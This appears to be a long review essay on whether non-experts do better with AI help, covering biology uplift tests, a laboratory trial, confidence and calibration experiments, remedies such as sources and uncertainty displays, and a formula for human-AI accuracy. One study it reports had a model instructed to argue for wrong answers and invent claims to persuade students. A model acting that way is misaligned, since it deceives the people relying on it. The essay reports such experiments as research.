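An odds ratio is a reasonable choice for combining tests with very different starting points, but calling it "times more accurate" is wrong. Someone who starts at 50% can't become four times more accurate, because that would require a score of 200%. The ratio of accuracies can also be larger than 4.16 on individual tests, such as the virology test, where it is 5.4 and the odds ratio is 7.1.

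The adjusted 17% is lower than any of the assisted novices' scores in the table of written tests. Low scores elsewhere in the study may be part of the reason, and the way such statistical models average probably is too. Suppose that people answer half of the questions correctly 3% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Their average test score would be 31.5%. A model that averages log-odds instead would estimate that people get a typical question right about 18% of the time, which is also a valid summary but not a test score.

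### When participants had the right source

AI access did not help on one of the coding tests, a long exercise in several parts. The web-only group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, not a significant difference. All participants had received the research paper behind the exercise and had two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting it.

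If they are right, much of AI's help to novices on the other tests comes from finding the relevant information quickly, as the assistant did in 2022 when it located passages in long stories. This explanation fits the notes of one web-only participant, who described this exercise as manageable without an LLM compared with tasks that needed a lot of information. But the test differed from the others in too many ways to settle the question, including its participants and format, and the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version for human participants. A cleaner experiment would be to give the right source to half of the people taking an ordinary written test.

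### The exception on Humanity's Last Exam

On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average model. This was the only written test on which they clearly beat the best model. Lay people had found the exam very hard in Xu and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues think the result suggests that going back and forth with a model helps most on less structured, open-ended tasks.

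The result depends on very few answers. The study used 18 questions from this test, with one participant per question in each condition, so the novices' score of 27.8% is five correct answers out of 18. Someone with a 21.1% chance of answering each question correctly, which matches the best model's score, would get five or more right about one time in three. The 95% confidence interval for the novices' score runs from about 10% to 53%.

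This was also one of the two tests whose questions a few participants found online. They may not have used the answers, but using just one would have been enough to create the lead, since four out of 18 is 22.2%. This is probably the test on which the team stopped collecting data early, which would explain why it has the fewest questions and only one participant per question.

It is also unclear how open-ended these questions were. Zhang and colleagues list the format as short answer, but in the notes they print as an example, the participant discusses "answer choices" and says why option C was hard to judge. The explanation could still be correct, but supporting it would require a larger set of unpublished questions.

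### Checking and deferring

Elsewhere, assisted novices often scored well below the best model. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the best model was identified by its score, which participants couldn't know in advance. On the pathogen test, the novices matched the average model almost exactly. They could also lose marks through the way they asked the models. According to the same example notes from Humanity's Last Exam, a model looked for the best answers instead of all the correct ones, a mistake that would lose the whole mark on a select-all question.

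According to Zhang and colleagues, 83.1% of AI-assisted participants tried to verify the models' answers, and 51.9% were unsure which model to trust. A language model produced these figures by checking whether the notes participants wrote after each task mentioned each behavior at least once. The percentages therefore don't measure how often people verified answers or whether their checks could have exposed a mistake.

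The figures can't be shares of the 57 participants either, because 47 out of 57 is 82.5% and 48 out of 57 is 84.2%, so no number of people gives 83.1%. However, 64 out of 77 is 83.1%, and every other percentage for the AI condition also fits a base of 77. The web-only percentages fit a base of 68. The study doesn't explain either base. Most likely, each person was counted once for every test they took. Ten people on six written tests would supply up to 60 of the 77, and people on the coding tests could supply the rest. If so, the ten people who took the written tests affect these percentages far more than the other 47 do.

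One participant wrote in their notes that Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether an answer option was correct, so they looked for outside evidence to settle it. Comparing models in this way can expose mistakes that someone using a single model might miss, since a model that repeats the same mistake can seem reliable. Comparison doesn't help when the models share a mistake, and a participant on another test wrote that they didn't get stuck because the models mostly gave similar answers.

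Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and they suspect that novices relied on AI too little. This is plausible, because a person who would score 5.1% alone loses far more by overriding a model that scores 37.6% than by following it. If participants had copied such a model on 70% of the virology questions and answered the rest as they did without AI, they would have scored 27.9%, almost exactly their actual score, though they may not have behaved that way. The link between deference and scores may also have another cause. People may find it easier to accept an answer when all the models agree, and models are probably right more often on those questions.

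The researchers also suggest that AI helped mainly by getting people to correct major errors. They estimate that it made such corrections more common by 37 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67 points. The raw counts show a much smaller difference, with major corrections appearing in the notes of 13 of the 77 cases with AI and seven of the 68 without. When asked which kind of help was most useful, participants most often chose explaining concepts (35%), followed by finding information (25%). Only 12% chose detecting errors.

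### Confidence

Participants in both conditions were overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, about 45% of their answers were correct with AI and about 35% without it. The assisted novices were also more accurate at every other confidence level above 40%, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI improved calibration.

Calibration improved in the narrow sense that confidence and accuracy were closer together, but people did not necessarily become better judges of their own answers. When everybody is overconfident, anything that raises accuracy more than confidence will improve calibration.

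Assisted participants also gave many more answers with very high confidence. Their ratings cluster between 90 and 100, while web-only ratings are spread more widely. Assisted participants could therefore make more confident mistakes in total, even though a smaller share of their confident answers are wrong. For example, if assisted participants were certain of their answers to 40 of 100 questions and web-only participants to 20, the assisted group would make 22 mistakes among those answers and the web-only group 13.

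When web-only novices were certain of an answer, they were right much more often than their overall scores of 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the pathogen test would suggest. But the calibration figures combine several tests that differ in difficulty. If novices were certain mostly on the easier tests, they may have recognized which tests were easy without knowing which of their answers within a test were right.

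### Novices in a physical laboratory

A written question describes the problem for the novice and often lists possible answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices without either kind of help. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks such as pipetting accurately and keeping cells alive. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They blocked AI tools on the web-only group's devices and network rather than relying on participants to avoid them.

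The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.759). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance for an odds ratio of 3. They had expected far more people to succeed, as had the specialists and skilled forecasters they surveyed, who predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

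Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a gain as large as the one on the tests. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 23%, which is 17 or 18 people instead of four. That would be a 3.4-fold increase, which is above the trial's 95% confidence interval upper limit of 2.62.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI were more likely to succeed at cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059). In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of these, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*,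 a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports a lead at 16 of 17 steps that was not statistically significant. These counts are less impressive than they sound, because people must finish the early steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

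Hong and colleagues suggest that tests overstate how useful AI is to novices because specialists write the questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or how to recognize a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues' results support only part of this explanation. Their novices also struggled to get the models' best answers, yet AI raised their scores more than fivefold on the virology test, one of the tests Hong and colleagues have in mind. Both studies used models from the same period, but the test gave novices a specialist's account of what had gone wrong, which they could paste into a chatbot without understanding it. In the laboratory, novices had to notice the problem, decide which details mattered and describe them before any model could help, and then carry out the advice by hand.

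## Whether confidence follows the AI's correctness

People with AI help were often too sure of wrong answers, both after web research in Recchia and colleagues' study and on Zhang and colleagues' biology tests. Other experiments measure confidence in more detail, although most use much easier questions. They provide evidence on whether AI help raises people's confidence more than their accuracy, and on whether people are more confident when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

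Suppose Anna and Ben are guessing on two-option questions, with 50% accuracy and 50% confidence. They then get help from an AI that is right 75% of the time, and both copy all its answers.

| With the AI's help | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 75% | 91% |
| Confidence when the AI is right | 75% | 96% |
| Confidence when the AI is wrong | 75% | 76% |

Anna's confidence has risen exactly as much as her accuracy, but she is as sure of the AI's wrong answers as of its right ones. Ben is overconfident by 16 points, yet he could find the AI's mistakes by rechecking the answers he feels least sure of. His problem is also easier to fix, because anyone who knows his record can scale his confidence down.

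### Before and after seeing the AI's answer

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured people's accuracy and confidence before and after they saw a model's answer. GPT-4o, not a specialist, wrote the yes-or-no questions from facts that a program had combined from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Without help, people got about 63% right, which is what they would score if they knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest.

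The analysis covers 1,161 online participants, who each answered ten questions and were paid under a scheme that rewarded honest confidence ratings. They could then revise their answers. Before revising, one group saw the answer of GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.1, another group saw both the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw nothing new.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
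|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
| AI's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| AI's answer and its stated confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

Confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy in both groups that saw the AI's answer. The models' stated confidence made this mismatch worse, probably because it was much too high. On these questions, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time but gave an average confidence of 94%.

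The paper splits its results by how confident the AI was, but it doesn't split participants' confidence by whether the AI was right. The AI's confidence is a fair substitute for its correctness because the models' more confident answers were more often correct. The table gives changes relative to the control group. Each confidence figure is the sum of the reported changes in accuracy and overconfidence.

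| What participants saw | AI's confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 80–90% | −3.3 points | +10.0 points |
| AI's answer | Above 90% | +10.3 points | +9.8 points |
| AI's answer and its stated confidence | 80–90% | −2.8 points | +13.2 points |
| AI's answer and its stated confidence | Above 90% | +12.5 points | +16.6 points |

People who saw only the AI's answers became about ten points more confident whether or not the answers helped them, which suggests that they couldn't tell good answers from bad and were overconfident. Seeing the AI's stated confidence may have helped people distinguish a little, since their confidence rose 17 points when the answers helped and 13 when they didn't. But that difference is small, and both increases were larger than among people who saw only the answers.

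The effect appeared mainly on answers that people had been relatively unsure of at first. On these, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 9 points and confidence by about 16. When the AI's stated confidence was also shown, the gains were 12 and 26 points. Where people had started out more confident, they hardly changed. Non-experts facing specialist questions are mostly unsure, so the results for unsure answers are probably the better guide to how they would react.

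### The model's confidence and the reader's

Sun and colleagues showed participants a bare yes or no. A chatbot normally adds an explanation, and the reader has to judge from the text how far to trust the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this judgment with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. In an illustration from the paper, the correct answer is A, but the model gives answer C a probability of 46%, and a reader who sees only the explanation gives C 95%.

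Participants rated answers that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model, gave to MMLU exam questions, and answers that a version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions. The exam questions are more like expert-written questions than Wikidata puzzles are, though many are easy to look up.

Participants overestimated how often the models were right, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. The models therefore contained some information about likely errors that didn't reach participants. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

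The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on this sample. The effect of explanation length is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately varied it.

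### Giving up "I don't know"

The experiments on expert-written questions mostly asked participants to answer even when they had no idea. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. These questions resist searching for a different reason from GPQA's. They require no training, but hardly anyone has written the answers down.

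The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 17% to 44% of the time without AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 6% of the time with AI available. Their accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, on average. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%.

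Financial incentives helped a little. In the same experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money for declining. Among participants with AI, those with money at stake asked for its advice less often than those without, and their accuracy was 17% instead of 10%. But they still declined only 2% of the time, so they must have answered wrongly about 81% of the time, losing an average of 38 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents.

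Under these rules, answering is worthwhile only when a participant is more than 50% sure. The AI group's mistake was believing the AI. Their average confidence was 74, so answering nearly every question made sense given what they believed. People without AI also answered too often, declining only 21% of the time although their average confidence was 38.

Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong is useful because it shows that a false answer can replace "I don't know", and that people often fail to notice the error. If the source were reliable, there would be no problem with people saying "I don't know" less often. The false answers also replaced some correct ones, since people with AI got fewer questions right than people without it.

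The design can't show how often AI misleads people in practice. Three leading models that the researchers also tried were often right on these questions, apart from the one about Monica's vehicle, so a group using one of them might well have scored higher than the group without AI. The design also can't show whether people are less confident when the AI is wrong, because participants saw almost no right answers from it.

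The results could reflect sensible delegation, because the participants didn't know that somebody had selected the questions to make the AI fail. If a person's usual chatbot is right 80% of the time, 76% confidence in an answer she can't check is reasonable. It looks absurd only on a sample made up almost entirely of the chatbot's failures. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the tool's unreliability rules out sensible delegation.

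### An assistant with a record of being wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people stop trusting an assistant after it has misled them several times. They used 30 two-option questions that they put together themselves, mostly puzzles about physics and probability. The questions require no specialist training, but students got only about half of them right, no better than guessing.

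Students first answered all 30 questions without outside help, then discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. The table shows how often students switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

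| Fifth question | Told the right answers along the way? | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was sure of and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust the unreliable model less, though it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. Without that feedback, the model's accuracy made no significant difference to students' trust. The first two rows come from separate experiments, but the last two come from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain the contrast.

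In the first experiment, students' average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21 to 76, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. If 0 means having no preference, as the researchers' calculations assume, the rise in confidence is equivalent to going from 60% sure to 88% sure. The model was right only half the time on this question, so agreeing with it couldn't have raised accuracy or justified more confidence.

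Students noticed some false arguments. Across the first two experiments, the model changed their minds on the first question they discussed, which they had felt sure about, 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions they were unsure of, as non-experts usually are with specialist questions, the model was at least as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

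Whether the model gave arguments also mattered. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of students who got no feedback when it defended a right answer and 48% when it defended a wrong one. Other students saw only a one-line message naming an answer, and they accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones (32% versus 25%). Arguments therefore made students easier to persuade, but also gave them a basis for judging whether the answer was right.

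These models were instructed to persuade, which is a harsher condition than ordinary error. Even so, the results suggest that participants in the 2022 exam-question experiment may have learned when to trust the assistant partly because they saw the correct answer after every question.

### Remedies

A useful remedy has to lower trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. Suppose that, on two-option questions, a warning makes people reject an extra tenth of both the AI's right answers and its wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time, people lose nine correct answers per hundred questions and gain one.

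Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people two-option questions based on facts from two children's books, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The questions were much less specialized than graduate-level chemistry, but the researchers kept only those that most people in a pilot had answered wrongly. The AI's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

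*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used questions closer to the expert-written kind. Its 192 participants, who had degrees but no medical jobs, answered medical questions that most laypeople can't readily answer, even with a popular search engine. Participants could search the web. Some saw an uncertainty score for the AI's whole response, some saw a score for each step of its reasoning, and some saw the uncertain words highlighted. In both studies, the AI was right exactly half the time.

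| Added to the AI's response | Study | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, to a bare answer | Kim and colleagues | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Sources, to a bare answer | Kim and colleagues | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Sources, to an explained answer | Kim and colleagues | 78% → 80% | 83% → 77% |
| Uncertainty of the whole response | Villavicencio and colleagues | 82% → 77% | 47% → 56% |
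| Uncertainty of each step | Villavicencio and colleagues | 82% → 82% | 47% → 51% |
| Uncertainty of each word | Villavicencio and colleagues | 82% → 88% | 47% → 58% |

Sources are the only addition here that moved agreement in the right direction in both columns. But adding them to a bare answer raised people's confidence in their own final answers even when the AI was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 to 5.5 when it was right. Some of the increase when the AI was wrong may be justified, because it includes people who rejected the AI's answer after reading a source.

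Most participants (189 of 308) didn't open a single link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. The links were real and mostly accurate, and a single fact was usually enough to answer the question. But for a specialist question, such as the chemistry example about the strong base, opening the right page may not be enough.

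People were also less likely to agree with wrong answers whose explanations visibly contradicted themselves. They agreed with 70% of these, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. In one self-contradictory response, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. But only three explanations contained a contradiction, and all three supported wrong answers, so the study can't show whether a harmless slip in a correct answer would reduce agreement just as much. This is a serious gap because Recchia and colleagues' chat participants lost more right answers by doubting the AI than they gained.

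Stated uncertainty did worse than sources at making people's confidence follow the AI's correctness. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, a score for the whole response lowered people's confidence in their own answers by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, whether the AI was right or wrong. Scores for each step lowered it by 0.4 points when the AI was right and 0.3 when it was wrong. Highlighting uncertain words significantly increased overall agreement with the AI. None of the three displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

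Even without an uncertainty display, people in that study were fairly good at telling when the AI was wrong. They rated their confidence in its answers at 4.2 out of 5 when it was right and 2.8 when it was wrong. With a score for the whole response, the ratings were 3.9 and 3.1, so the gap narrowed. The interaction between the type of display and the AI's correctness was not significant, so the narrowing may be chance, but the ratings show no sign that the scores helped.

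The study's design may partly explain this. Villavicencio and colleagues balanced their eight questions by the AI's correctness and by its level of uncertainty. If this means uncertain answers were right as often as confident ones, the scores contained no information about which answers to doubt. The scores for each step also made people check less, with links opened on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores.

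Steyvers and colleagues had more success with wording. They had the models write versions of each explanation that sounded unsure, moderately sure or very sure. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence came closer to the models' accuracy, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Unlike a general warning, this lowers trust mainly where the model is more likely to be wrong.

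But it can work only as well as the model's own confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of models and tasks, for a method that measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question vary in meaning. That is well above chance, but many errors are still hard to tell from correct answers. In one example, a model has well-calibrated confidence and is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Out of 100 answers, a user would be left with at most 37 right ones and about two wrong ones.

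In Xu and colleagues' study, telling readers how confident GPT-5-mini was would not have helped them with questions about deception, because its confidence there was close to useless for judging whether its answers were correct.

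## When a non-expert with an AI can do better than the AI alone

Well-placed confidence is useful only if it leads people to keep the AI's right answers and replace its wrong ones. Suppose the AI alone answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. The person keeps a share *k* of those right answers and corrects a share *o* of the wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is then

*a*·*k* + (1 − *a*)·*o*

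In the first section's example, *a* was 60%, *k* was 90% and *o* was 7.5%, which gives the assisted participant's score of 57%.

Compared with copying the AI, the person loses *a*·(1 − *k*) by giving up right answers and gains (1 − *a*)·*o* by correcting wrong ones. The pair therefore beats the AI only if the gain is larger than the loss. The table shows what share of the AI's errors a person must correct to break even.

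| AI alone | Keeps 90% of right answers | Keeps 95% | Keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 96% | Impossible | Impossible | 24% |

The leading models now score about 96% on GPQA Diamond. Someone who rejects 5% of such a model's right answers loses 4.8 points. Correcting all of the model's errors would gain her only 4 points, so she would still score lower than the model alone. In general, a person can beat the AI only if the AI's accuracy, *a*, is below 1/(2 − *k*), where *k* is the share of the AI's right answers that she keeps. If she keeps 95% of them, the AI's accuracy must be below 95.2%.

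Noticing an error is also not enough to correct it, unless the question has only two options. A person who rejects a wrong answer on a four-option question and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. To correct 15% of the errors this way, she has to reject 45% of the wrong answers while rejecting only 5% of the right ones. On a select-all question with seven statements, there are 127 other ways to mark the statements, so a random guess among them will be right less than 1% of the time.

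The formula doesn't predict *k* or *o*, and both probably change as AI improves. The remaining errors are likely to be harder for a layperson to spot, in which case *o* falls as the threshold rises.

### The experiments side by side

The table gives individual scores, rounded to whole percentages. A dash means that the study gives no figure.

| Study and participants | Questions | Format | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
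|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 4 contractors | MMLU exams | Four options, chat | 57% (best method 66%) | 57% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, 4 contractors | QuALITY stories | Four options, chat and text | 59% (best method 67%) | 49% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, 192 online participants | Law, surgery, Lojban | Two options, chat | 75% | 55% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers | Law, surgery, Lojban | Two options, AI's answer and web | 75% | 73% (web, ten other people) | 73–74% |
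| Xu and colleagues, online raters | 122 questions the AI was unsure of | Mixed, two suggested answers | 38% | 28% | 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ten novices | Virology | Select all, several chatbots | 38% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 5% (web) | 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ten novices | Human pathogens | Select all, several chatbots | 41% (average model) | 10% (web) | 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ten novices | Humanity's Last Exam | Several chatbots | 21% (best model) | – | 28% |
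| Chang and colleagues, online participants | High-school math from MMLU | Four options, chat | 85% | 41% | 70–73% |

People clearly beat the AI only in the 2022 experiment. Those participants must have corrected at least about 43% of the model's errors on each task, or nearly 30% of the errors its best method made, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. They could correct errors because they already knew many of the exam answers and could look things up in the stories. The lead on Humanity's Last Exam rests on so few answers that it may well be luck.

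In Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, participants corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors. That would have been more than enough to outperform the AI alone if they had kept 95% of its right answers, but their overall score implies that they kept only about 82%. At that rate, they needed to correct 54% of its errors.

Xu and colleagues' raters did worse on both counts. With two suggested answers, they kept 61% of the AI's right answers and corrected 25% of its wrong ones. They still matched the AI because it was right on only 38% of these questions, so correcting 24% of its wrong answers was enough to make up for the right ones they lost. When a study finds that people matched or beat an AI, the main reason may therefore be that the AI did poorly.

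You can't work out *k* and *o* from the total score alone. The 74% in Recchia and colleagues' research experiment could come from people who kept 95% of the right answers and corrected 11% of the wrong ones, or from people who kept 90% and corrected 26%. The second group would be much better at catching errors but would reject too many right answers.

### Rejected right answers and missed errors

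A person who catches none of the AI's errors but keeps all of its right answers gets the same score as the AI. Missed errors can therefore stop a pair from beating the AI, but they can't make it score lower than the AI. If a pair does worse than the AI alone, the person must have rejected some of the AI's right answers.

In the chat experiment, participants lost about 13 points on questions GPT-3.5 had originally answered correctly and gained about 9 by correcting its errors, which explains why they scored four points below the model alone. Some of the losses may have occurred because GPT-3.5 changed its answer under questioning, so participants did not necessarily reject all the right answers themselves. They also left errors worth almost 16 points uncorrected. Catching more errors and keeping more right answers would both have helped, but advice to be more skeptical may lead people to reject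 more right answers as well as catch more errors.

The reverse seems to have happened in the follow-up by Shi and colleagues. Their published percentages, which are for majority votes, allow an estimate of how three suggested answers from Claude Sonnet changed what people did.

| Raters | Right when Sonnet was right | Right when Sonnet was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
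| With Sonnet's suggestions | 84% | 21% | about 62% |

Sonnet's suggestions led raters to choose more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Raters were right on 84% of the questions Sonnet answered correctly, so to match its overall score of 65.3%, they would have had to be right on about 31% of the questions it missed. Unaided raters had answered more than 31% of those missed questions correctly, so the knowledge needed to beat Sonnet was available without its help.

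People's mistakes were fairly different from the models'. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between two sources' errors, where 1 would mean that both always fail on the same questions. It was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who always knew which source to believe would score 78% to 79% by choosing between people and a model, compared with 75% by choosing between the two models. People could therefore add more than a second model could, but neither the raters nor the routing rules could tell when to use people's answers.

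### Right answers that never come up

A person can also miss an answer that the AI would have given if she had asked properly, which lowers *k* even if she trusts the AI. Suppose the AI's right answer comes up in 80% of the conversations where it could, and she accepts it 95% of the time when it does. If she can't find the answer on her own, *k* is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. If the AI alone is right 75% of the time, she would then have to correct 72% of its errors to match its accuracy.

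Chang and colleagues designed their study to measure this gap. They ran each of 396 MMLU questions 50 times on GPT-4o and 50 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model. People then answered the same questions by chatting with one of the models and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. Half of the 650 participants in the main study first tried each question themselves, and the others went straight to the chatbot. Where the two groups' scores differ, the table gives both as a range.

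| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | 99% | 90–92% | 88% | 86–90% |
| High-school math | 85% | 70–73% | 64% | 62–64% |
| College math | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46–48% |
| Conceptual physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67–73% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 78–79% | 49% | 72–74% |

People using GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone in all four math and physics subjects, by 7 to 21 points. People using Llama roughly matched it in math and significantly beat it only on moral scenarios, where people without AI had scored 79%. On average, GPT-4o's lead over Llama was 25 points when the models worked alone, but only 5 to 9 when people used them. This is unsurprising given the formula, because people using a more accurate model have more right answers to lose and fewer errors to correct.

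Some people using GPT-4o gave a wrong final answer to a question that the model had answered correctly all 50 times on its own. In nearly two thirds of these conversations, GPT-4o gave no clear answer (43%) or a wrong one (21%), so the person never had a right answer to accept or reject. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real message did not closely restate the question.

Conversation sometimes helped the model, too. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model alone almost never got right but a person using it did. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had supplied the correct answer. So, as in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, a corrected error does not always show that the person recognized a false claim.

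The problem may be smaller than Chang and colleagues' study suggests, because their software prevented participants from copying and pasting the question. They wanted to discourage cheating and to imitate someone who has a question in mind but not in writing. That is reasonable for everyday use, but a person with a written exam question would normally paste it. Recchia and colleagues' chat participants had a button that sent the original question to the model, so poor phrasing was unlikely to keep them from getting its answer. The laboratory novices in Hong and colleagues' trial were more like the user Chang and colleagues had in mind, since they had no written question to paste.

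How researchers test the AI alone matters just as much. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single letter, it got only 49% of the high-school math questions right, compared with 85% when it could write freely. People using it scored 70% to 73%. They would have done better by pasting in each question and copying the answer, yet compared with the single-letter score, they appear to have improved on the AI by more than 20 points. The participants in the 2022 experiment, by contrast, outscored their model even when it used its best method.

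### A hundred earlier experiments

Many experiments paired people with AI before chatbots became common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The paper compares their performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction. Values around 0.2 count as small and those around 0.5 as medium.

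| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. In 249 of the 370 comparisons, the AI alone did better than the person alone. Results varied so widely between experiments that the averages don't reliably predict the result for any single task.

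Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with help, so they corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, non-experts facing search-resistant questions are in the worst position to decide this, because they know little about the subject and the AI is usually more accurate than they are.

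The cross-study table mostly fits this pattern. In nearly every case where the AI was far ahead of people alone, pairs fell short of the AI or at best matched it. The main exception is the QuALITY result, where the model scored ten points higher than people alone but the pair beat the model by a wide margin. Those participants had lacked time rather than the ability to judge an answer.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about current chatbots because its search ended in mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which was often just a suggested answer with a confidence level or an explanation. People who are shown a finished prediction can reject it or fail to notice that it is wrong, but a poor question can't keep them from getting it. They also can't keep questioning the system until it contradicts itself, as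 some of Recchia and colleagues' participants did.

Results also differed by the kind of AI. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, pairs scored −0.59 with simpler "shallow" models and −0.02 with deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models. Pairs' scores also rose over time, from −0.56 in 2020 to +0.11 in 2023. These differences don't establish that people work better with modern AI or that the losses have ended.

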